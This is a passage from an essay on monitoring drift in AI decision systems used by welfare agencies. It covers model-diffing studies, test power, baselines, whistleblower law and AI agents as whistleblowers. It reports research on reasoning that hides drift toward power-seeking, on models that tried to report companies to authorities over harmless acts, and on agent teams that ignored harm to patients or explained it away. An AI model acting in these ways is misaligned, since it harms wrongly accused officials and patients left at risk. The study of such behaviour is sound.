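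Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the newer version used more tables, although nobody had chosen tables as a metric. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies containing a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter check. One language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes a hypothesis about how the two models that wrote them differ. Another language model uses the hypothesis to guess which of the two wrote each new reply. The researchers keep the hypothesis only if these guesses beat chance, after allowing for the number of hypotheses tested. When they planted 36 different personalities in a model, one at a time, the method identified the personality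 in every run.

They then applied it to a model after editing just ten facts in it. The edited model often drifted off topic to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because some of the edits concerned that part of the world. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. The open comparison caught these side effects after a fixed metric, the score on a standard test of the model's yes-or-no answers, had shown almost no change.

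A welfare agency could run the same files through the old and new versions of its decision system and compare the letters they produce.

| Method | What the agency needs | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Two batches of decisions and a similarity score | An alarm, and a measure of how far apart the batches are |
| Classifier | Thousands of files labelled old or new | How often the guesses are right, and which features they rely on |
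| Model diffing | Responses from both versions to the same files | Sentences that describe the differences |

### The choices inside the monitor

None of these methods is free of metrics. In the waiver example, if the two-sample test counts two decisions as similar when they have the same result, the distance between the two periods is exactly zero, because the overall waiver rate is 33 percent in both. If the decisions must also match on whether the applicant was ill, the distance rises to 0.0036, which the test could detect with a large enough sample. Gao and colleagues write that the choice of similarity score "determines the test's semantics and power".

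Some similarity scores are *universal*, meaning that with enough data they detect any difference. One of these counts two texts as similar only if they are identical. But a few hundred letters may contain no identical pair, so the test would have nothing to compare. Gao and colleagues got better results by counting the positions at which two texts had the same word or word fragment. With about ten replies per prompt, this test typically had a 77 percent chance of detecting the alterations they tried, but it was much weaker when the only alteration was a slight rounding of the model's internal numbers.

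A better-designed test can't avoid this trade-off. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit on tests that check whether data fit a stated distribution. Data can depart from that distribution in infinitely many unrelated directions, and a test's *power* in one of them is its chance of raising an alarm when the data have moved that way. A test that ignored the data and raised an alarm 5 percent of the time would have a power of 5 percent in every direction. Janssen showed that for changes up to any given size, every test is almost as bad as this one except in a limited set of directions.

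The proof rests on an inequality that works like a budget:

sum over unrelated directions of (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

Here α is the false alarm rate and K is the size of the change relative to the chance variation in the data. If α is 5 percent and K is 2, the budget is about 2.5. A test designed for a single direction would catch a change of this size 52 percent of the time. No test can have at least a 50 percent chance of catching it in more than 12 directions.

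The maximum number of directions in which a test can have high power grows quickly with the size of the change. At a K of 2.8, a test designed for one direction has 80 percent power, and no test could match that power in more than about 215 directions. That is still far fewer than the 1,023 directions in which decisions can shift among 1,024 types of case. The figure of 215 is an upper limit, and a real test may reach 80 percent power in far fewer directions.

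The limit also applies to tests that compare two batches. Anyone who knew the old distribution exactly could simulate an old batch and run the two-batch test on it and the new batch, so a two-batch test can't have more power than the theorem allows.

Janssen concludes that statisticians should find out which kinds of change each test detects best and choose among tests according to what matters in the case at hand. For instance, the widely used Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive to shifts in the median. If the welfare agency applied it to the sizes of waived debts, the test would tend to detect a rise in the typical debt sooner than a spread towards very small and very large debts.

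General tests are still useful despite the theorem. K grows with the number of decisions, so a general test can eventually detect a lasting change that a fixed metric would never register. But a more general test needs more data. Janssen (2003) showed in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* that, for the best all-round tests, the change needed for a given power grows with the fourth root of the number of directions. Covering 16 times as many directions roughly doubles the change needed or, for a change of the same size, quadruples the number of decisions needed.

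### Prompts as hidden metrics

The choice of prompts limits what model diffing can find. Kempf and colleagues tested two methods on a model that some of them had trained, in an earlier project, to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found the assumption. The model showed it when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so. Even on those, the assumption appeared in fewer than 7 percent of replies, and no more often than in the original model. Both methods instead reported real but incidental changes, such as shorter answers.

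Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about gender might have worked, but someone would have to suspect the assumption before choosing the prompts. They also warn that researchers haven't tested these methods enough to use them on their own as audits.

Pope and colleagues found the same dependence with a model that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Their method found no differences from the original model in any of three runs when it used prompts about personality and values. When the prompts asked the models to complete statements about people and other subjects, the method confirmed an average of ten of 50 hypotheses. The altered model left more blanks and got more facts wrong. An auditor who used only the personality prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

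Designers make less visible choices too. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) present a tool that finds, without preset categories, kinds of text on which one model outperforms another. They still had to decide how to represent each word, how much weight to give the models' performance and how small a difference to ignore.

These choices are less restrictive than a fixed list of metrics. The comparison found tables even though nobody chose the general chatbot prompts with tables in mind. A welfare agency also has an advantage over the researchers because it can use its own files as prompts. If one file in ten contains a hospital letter, the comparison will include many such letters. Drift that affects only a rare illness could still go undetected, as the assumption about gender did.

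### The cost of watching a thousand features

Suppose the share of decisions refusing a waiver because of missing paperwork rises from 10 to 12 percent. If the agency had chosen beforehand to monitor this feature, it would need about 3,800 cases from each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

If the agency tests the feature as one of 1,000, the *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5 percent among them to limit false alarms, and the agency then needs about 11,700 cases from each period. A city with 10,000 applicants a year could monitor one chosen feature with yearly batches, but it would need more than a year to collect a large enough batch to test all 1,000.

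Testing 1,000 features instead of one only triples the number of cases needed. Testing all 499,500 pairs of those features would raise the number to about 18,600, provided the pair itself became as common as in the example. A large agency can therefore quite easily supply enough cases to monitor its decisions without choosing a metric.

Changes in rare features are harder to detect. A rise from 1 to 1.2 percent is proportionally just as large, but detecting it takes about 42,700 cases per period, even if the agency chose the feature beforehand. If the agency doesn't record a feature, it can't detect a change in it with any number of cases.

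### Which baseline to use

Suppose refusals for missing paperwork start at 10 percent of decisions and rise by 0.2 percentage points a month, reaching 22 percent after five years. An agency that makes 3,800 decisions a month and compares each month only with the one before will probably never learn of the rise. Each comparison has about a 6 percent chance of raising an alarm, barely more than the 5 percent chance if nothing were changing. The agency would need around 356,000 decisions a month to detect a rise of 0.2 points reliably.

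If the agency instead compares each month with the first month, the gap reaches two points after ten months, and the agency then has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Both comparisons use the same data, so the agency only needs to keep its old decisions to gain this protection.

Some existing monitors use a moving baseline. Chauvin and colleagues compared each run of 24 hourly readings with the run just before it, and reported a change only if the difference was far above its recent average. This works well when a provider swaps one model for another overnight, but it could miss gradual drift. As an alternative, they mention *CUSUM* charts, which add up small deviations from a fixed level until the total crosses a threshold.

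A fixed baseline becomes outdated, however. If Parliament changed the rules on waivers, every later month would differ from the first for a good reason. The agency would then have to start a new baseline, which would include any drift that had built up. To avoid this, the agency could keep the original version of its system and a set of old files. Before each reset, it would run the files through the original and current versions, and an official would have to approve or correct any differences that the new rules don't explain.

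### Drift that reasoning hides

A monitor that checks only outputs can miss a change in the model that produces them. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) induced drift by training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. Kaplan varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, then asked the model unrelated questions about whether it would take resources or powers beyond what its task needed. The table shows how many percentage points lower the share of acceptable answers was than for a model trained only on correct medical advice.

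| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall when the model reasoned before answering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Fall when it answered immediately | 5 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 43 |

When the model reasoned first, Kaplan could detect no drift until 90 percent of the training answers were harmful, but when it answered immediately, it had drifted a long way by 75 percent. At that level, just 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid most of the drift. The reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers that followed, so it wasn't a cover for bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to take effect again, or that the medical training mainly affected how the model answers without reasoning.

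Drift in a welfare agency's system does no immediate harm if it never affects a decision. But if a manager shortened the system's reasoning to save money, years of accumulated drift could start affecting decisions all at once. The agency should therefore also test the system with reasoning switched off.

Kaplan used fixed sets of questions, so the study didn't test an open-ended monitor. Such a monitor might have detected that, after the medical training, the model often reached its text limit before answering, which the original model almost never did. But this happened on 30 percent of questions after training on correct advice and 40 percent after training on harmful advice, so an alarm based on it would have gone off for harmless training too.

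Readings of the model's internal activity had a similar weakness. They moved steadily as the harmful share grew, even when the answers didn't. But training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did. The readings showed that the model had changed, but they couldn't show that the change was bad without a comparison to the model trained only on correct advice.

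The study covered only two small models, and the other, Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't reason before answering. Whether reasoning hides drift as well in larger models is still unknown.

### False alarms

Repeated checks produce false alarms by chance. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, five years of monthly checks will produce three on average. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with *e-values*, which work like bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary dollar. With each new batch, it bets that something has changed, at odds that bring no expected profit if nothing has. It raises an alarm only if its money reaches $20. If nothing has changed, the chance of that ever happening is at most 5 percent, however often it checks.

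Technical differences also cause false alarms. Kaplan got readings up to about 3 points apart from the same model on different servers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that two-sample tests could give false results when companies ran the same model with different software. An agency can measure this noise by comparing its system with itself, as Kaplan did by asking every model each question twice.

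Very large agencies have the opposite problem to small ones. With a million decisions in each period, a monitor could reliably detect a shift from 10 to about 10.1 percent, so it might raise an alarm every month over changes that nobody cares about. The agency would have to set a minimum size for changes worth attention, which requires deciding how to measure change.

It also has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for tests that minimise the false alarm rate plus the rate of missed changes, which gives the two errors equal weight. For waivers, a missed change is worse, because it could leave sick people with debts they can't pay, while a false alarm takes up a few days of staff time.

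### From an alarm to a finding

A real, large change in decisions may occur without any change in the decision system. Suppose the system approves 80 percent of simple applications and 40 percent of complex ones. In a recession, more people have irregular earnings, and complex applications rise from a quarter of the total to a half. The overall approval rate falls from 70 to 60 percent, although the system treats each kind of case as before. A new law or a publicity campaign could have a similar effect.

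Running the same old files through both versions of the system rules out changes in the applicants as the cause of any difference in decisions. It doesn't test how the current version treats people unlike any in those files. It also can't show whether a difference is drift or a correct response to a new law, so someone who knows the law has to read the cases.

Outsiders who suspect that a model has changed may not get an explanation. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. An agency that rents its model could have the same problem unless its contract requires the provider to explain changes.

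Even a confirmed change in the system isn't an audit finding unless there is a norm to judge it against. If the waiver rate for sick people fell from 60 to 30 percent, the old rate may have been too generous. An auditor who used the agency's past record as the criterion would be assuming the past was better. Monitoring can identify the question officials need to answer and how many people the answer affects.

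Monitoring for change can't detect misalignment that was present from the start. The health algorithm predicted costs instead of illness every year, so comparing one year with the next would have shown no change. Robodebt also applied the same averaging rule throughout, but a baseline from before automation would have helped, because staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves. An agency that automates a decision should therefore keep a sample of what its staff decided beforehand, even though those decisions may also contain prejudices.

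## Whistleblowing when few people staff the process

Before agencies automated their decisions, their staff served as an informal baseline because they remembered how the office used to treat people. A caseworker who had waived sick people's debts for ten years would probably notice when the office stopped doing so, and could complain to a manager, a union or a journalist. A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports wrongdoing or harm to someone who may be able to stop it. Whistleblowers don't need a criterion or metric, so they could in principle expose lawful drift. But an agency that hands its decisions to an AI system employs fewer people who might become whistleblowers.

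### From unease to a response

Insiders know things that never reach an audit file. An auditor at the welfare agency might read 200 refusals and find a sensible reason in each, but an engineer there might remember the meeting where the team decided to tune the system to avoid mistaken waivers. Perhaps somebody asked how this would affect people with hospital letters, and nobody checked.

An engineer who starts to worry about this needs to find evidence. One forged invoice may be enough to show fraud, but showing drift requires test results or a comparison of old and new decisions, which the engineer may not have permission to collect.

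The engineer then has to tell someone. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that whistleblowers who didn't use a hotline or other formal channel most often went first to their direct supervisor (32 percent). At the agency, the supervisor may be the person who approved the change. The supervisor could investigate, explain the problem away or punish the engineer. If nothing happens, the engineer can go to a regulator, a legislator or the press, at greater personal risk.

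### Who exposes fraud

The best evidence that insiders matter comes from a survey of 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers, all investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds and internal audits 15 percent. External audits exposed only about 2 percent, although 83 percent of the organisations had external auditors checking their accounts. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so they exposed nearly a quarter of the frauds. The survey can't include frauds that nobody detected, and respondents chose which cases to submit.

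Employees play a smaller part in exposing large corporate scandals. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at big American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed each one. Employees did so in 17 percent of cases, the media in 13 percent, auditors in 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, in 7 percent. The two studies count different events. ACFE asked how an organisation first learned of a fraud, which often happens privately, while Dyck and colleagues looked for whoever made it public. Dyck and colleagues may also have undercounted employees who secretly tipped off a journalist.

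They argue that employees are well placed because their normal work exposes them to relevant information that an outsider would have to look for.

However, 82 percent of the employees who gave their names said that after speaking up they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. In health care, where such rewards are most often available, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. By contrast, the researchers found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

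Fraud is easier to report than drift because it breaks an existing norm. The employee can name what happened, and investigators have a reason to open a case. Whistleblower rewards also depend on recovering money, and there is none to recover when a welfare agency lawfully becomes stricter.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook, now Meta, concerned conduct closer to lawful harm. In 2018 the company began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a metric that counted likes, comments and reshares between users. No American law forbade the change, which Facebook said would bring friends and family closer together.

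But according to a summary of Haugen's complaints by the law and policy site Just Security, internal documents showed that Facebook's researchers had found the new ranking made outrage and misinformation more likely to spread. One Polish political party said it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative to keep people engaged. Facebook's own teams projected that dropping the model would cut misinformation by 30 to 50 percent, but the company kept the model.

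Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and led work on political misinformation. *Frances Haugen*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, traces her growing unease to Facebook's decision to dissolve her team after the 2020 US election. She left in May 2021 and consulted a lawyer at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid. That autumn she gave tens of thousands of pages to the *Wall Street Journal*, the SEC and Congress.

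She had seen harm, but the SEC enforces securities law, so in her eight complaints she accused Facebook of misleading investors. In the complaint about teenagers, she argued that if families knew how Instagram affected young people, the company might lose users and advertising revenue. Just Security points out that investors' legal claims would depend on whether Facebook had made false statements that mattered to them, not on whether it had put profits over people. A welfare agency has no investors to mislead, so its engineer couldn't appeal to this norm.

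Facebook called the reporting a mischaracterisation. It said it had intended the 2018 change to improve users' well-being and that it played a limited role in political polarisation. Its spokespeople pointed out that Haugen had testified about matters she hadn't worked on. The company paused work on a version of Instagram for children, and AIWI credits her evidence with influencing the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. But in 2022 Haugen said Meta had made few meaningful changes.

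Frances Haugen told the Senate that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook", and that even its own Oversight Board was as blind as the public (*Statement of Frances Haugen*, 2021). She knew more because Facebook's employees had studied the harm and recorded their findings. Where an AI system makes the decisions and few people work alongside it, perhaps nobody will have done that research.

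### The arithmetic of a smaller staff

If n people see a process, and each has an independent chance p of reporting a problem, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of speaking up, the chance of at least one report is about 87 percent with 200 people and about 5 percent with five. For five people to match the larger staff, each would need about a 33 percent chance of speaking up.

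The 1 percent figure is invented, and people in one office aren't independent, because they share managers, training and fears. Suppose half of all offices are so hostile to complaints that nobody ever reports, and in the other half each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of a report from an office of 200 falls to 49 percent, while for an office of five it stays at about 5 percent. Shared fear weakens the protection a large staff provides, though in this example the large office is still about ten times as likely to produce a report.

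People in large groups may also leave reporting to someone else. But this would cancel the advantage of numbers entirely only if each person in the office of 200 were about 40 times less likely to report than each person in the office of five. And one person who speaks up may encourage others to do the same.

The formula also assumes that everyone has noticed the problem. Suppose the welfare agency receives 40,000 waiver requests a year and 200 caseworkers decide 200 each. If one applicant in ten is seriously ill, each caseworker sees about 20 such people a year. When the approval rate for them falls from 60 to 30 percent, each caseworker grants them about 6 waivers a year instead of 12. Any one caseworker might attribute the drop to chance, but colleagues who talk over lunch could discover that they had all noticed it.

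After automation, five reviewers might read 200 files each. If the agency picked those files at random, about 100 would come from seriously ill people, and the fall from 60 waivers to 30 would be obvious once the reviewers compared notes. But an agency is more likely to send them the cases its system is least sure about, and those cases may look much the same after the drift as before. Reviewers who joined recently would also not remember that the office used to grant more waivers.

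One advantage of a small staff is that an engineer with database access can compare all 40,000 decisions in minutes, which no caseworker could do by reading files. This only helps if the engineer has a reason and permission to run the comparison, whereas caseworkers used to notice such things without trying.

An agency that automates still has customers and suppliers, and ACFE found that they provided almost a third of tips. A single customer can recognise a false invoice, but an advice centre that handles many refusals is more likely to notice drift in the agency's decisions.

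### Whether modern administrations hide failures

If fewer people see how decisions are made, fewer failures may become public. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, looked for a related pattern in ten wealthy democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu compared each country's score on a United Nations index of online public services with whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, recorded any incident there the following year.

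When a country's score on the online services index rose by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, the probability that the database recorded an incident there fell by about ten percentage points. Among countries with recorded incidents, the index didn't predict how many they had. Niu suggests that modern administrations absorb failures internally before the public hears of them.

The study offers weak support for the worry about staffing. It has only 80 observations, and its main result falls short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A second model passes the threshold but uses only six countries. Governments with better online services may also simply have fewer failures. The index measures digital services, not how many staff watch over automated decisions.

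### What the law protects

Legal protection matters more when only five people could have sent a report, because the agency can easily guess who did. But most of the relevant laws protect only people who report lawbreaking or serious danger.

| Law | Reports it protects | Does it cover lawful drift? |
|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | Probably not |
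| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic danger from the most advanced AI models, or breaches of SB 53 | No |
| US Dodd-Frank Act | Possible breaches of securities law | Only if a company misled investors about it |
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and certain other wrongs in federal agencies | Perhaps, in an extreme case |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI | Only if it creates such a danger |

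The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) aims to improve the enforcement of EU law. Its definition of a breach, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Definitions* (2019), goes slightly beyond lawbreaking to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules in the areas the directive covers. An engineer could argue that a system that quietly disadvantages sick people defeats the purpose of the AI Act, which aims to protect health and fundamental rights. But this argument is uncertain, and relying on it would be risky, because the article of the Act that applies the directive, quoted in DATUREX's *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024), refers only to "infringements".

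According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection against retaliation has applied to reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office also runs an online tool where insiders can report anonymously. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool accepts reports of "harmful practices" that could affect rights, health or public trust, as well as suspected infringements. So the engineer could report a concern about lawful drift, but that doesn't guarantee protection from the employer. The tool also covers only AI developers and systems that the AI Office supervises directly, which may well exclude a national welfare agency's system.

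California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. It lets them report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel. A gradual change in who gets a debt waiver falls far below this threshold, and the law doesn't cover the welfare agency's own employees.

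The Whistleblower Protection Act comes closest to covering drift in a US federal agency because it protects reports of gross mismanagement. But it generally excludes disagreement with policy decisions that lawfully use an agency's discretion. An employee could argue that nobody made a policy decision, since an update changed the weight given to illness by accident. That might avoid the exclusion, but the employee would still have to reasonably believe that the change amounted to gross mismanagement or another kind of wrongdoing listed in the Act.

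The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to people who work on AI in private companies. Its phrase "substantial and specific danger" would better fit a model that could help someone build a weapon than one that has become less generous.

Extending these laws to every lawful practice an employee dislikes would cause problems, because employees often disagree with policy and some would release people's medical files to make their case. A narrower rule could protect an employee who privately tells an ombudsman or legislative auditor that a decision system's results have changed and that no official seems to have approved the change. The employee wouldn't have to prove the change was bad. These reports would also give on-site examiners a place to start.

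### AI agents as whistleblowers

Perhaps AI agents could replace the missing witnesses. They read every file, don't fear for their careers and can compare thousands of cases. Developers have already tested whether agents that come across evidence of serious harm contact the authorities or take other steps to report it. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes two such tests, SnitchBench and WhistleBench.

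In a test that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 wrote to regulators after being given access to email, instructions to act boldly and evidence that a drug company had faked clinical trial results. Later that year, Anthropic studied whistleblowing with its Petri tool and found that models sometimes tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm.

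Even a fairly accurate agent could produce mostly false reports. Suppose 1,000 agencies use such agents and 20 have a serious problem. If the agents report half of the real problems and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the other agencies, they will send 10 true reports and 49 false ones. Investigators might start to ignore all the reports. A false report could also damage an innocent official's reputation or expose private files. An agent usually can't phone a colleague to ask whether what it found has an innocent explanation.

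Adding agents doesn't make up for the lost staff either, because two hundred copies of one model share the same blind spots. Agents are also easier to silence than people. A person who objects to an instruction may remember it for years, but an agency can replace an agent that objects too often with a version that doesn't, and might consider this a bug fix.

Agents that work in teams may be worse at raising concerns than agents that work alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Nobody could meet both goals with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between them. In some runs one agent did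 all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the two weakest. The researchers had another model annotate the agents' transcripts and found that teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data or to discover that it would miss sick patients. When teams discovered this, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points better than a team, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

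A second task, recommending news articles, gave a less clear result. Teams again let through more misinformation, but the same behaviours explained the gap less well for most models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and they measured whether agents fixed problems in their own work, not whether they reported problems to outsiders. Still, an agent that doesn't look for harm, or doesn't treat it as its responsibility, is unlikely to report it.

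The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. Letting the agents chat as a group or review one another's work didn't reliably help.

In the sepsis task, though, the agents knew from the start that missing patients was bad, and many teams still missed them. Nobody at the welfare agency has even written down that illness should keep its old weight. The agency could give one agent a broader job, such as looking for any group of applicants whose results have changed without an official's approval. That agent should run on a different model from the one that decides the cases, and send its evidence to a named person outside the team that manages the system. This person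 would check the evidence against the files before accusing anyone. They would need time to do this, the authority to demand an explanation, and legal protection if the agency objected.
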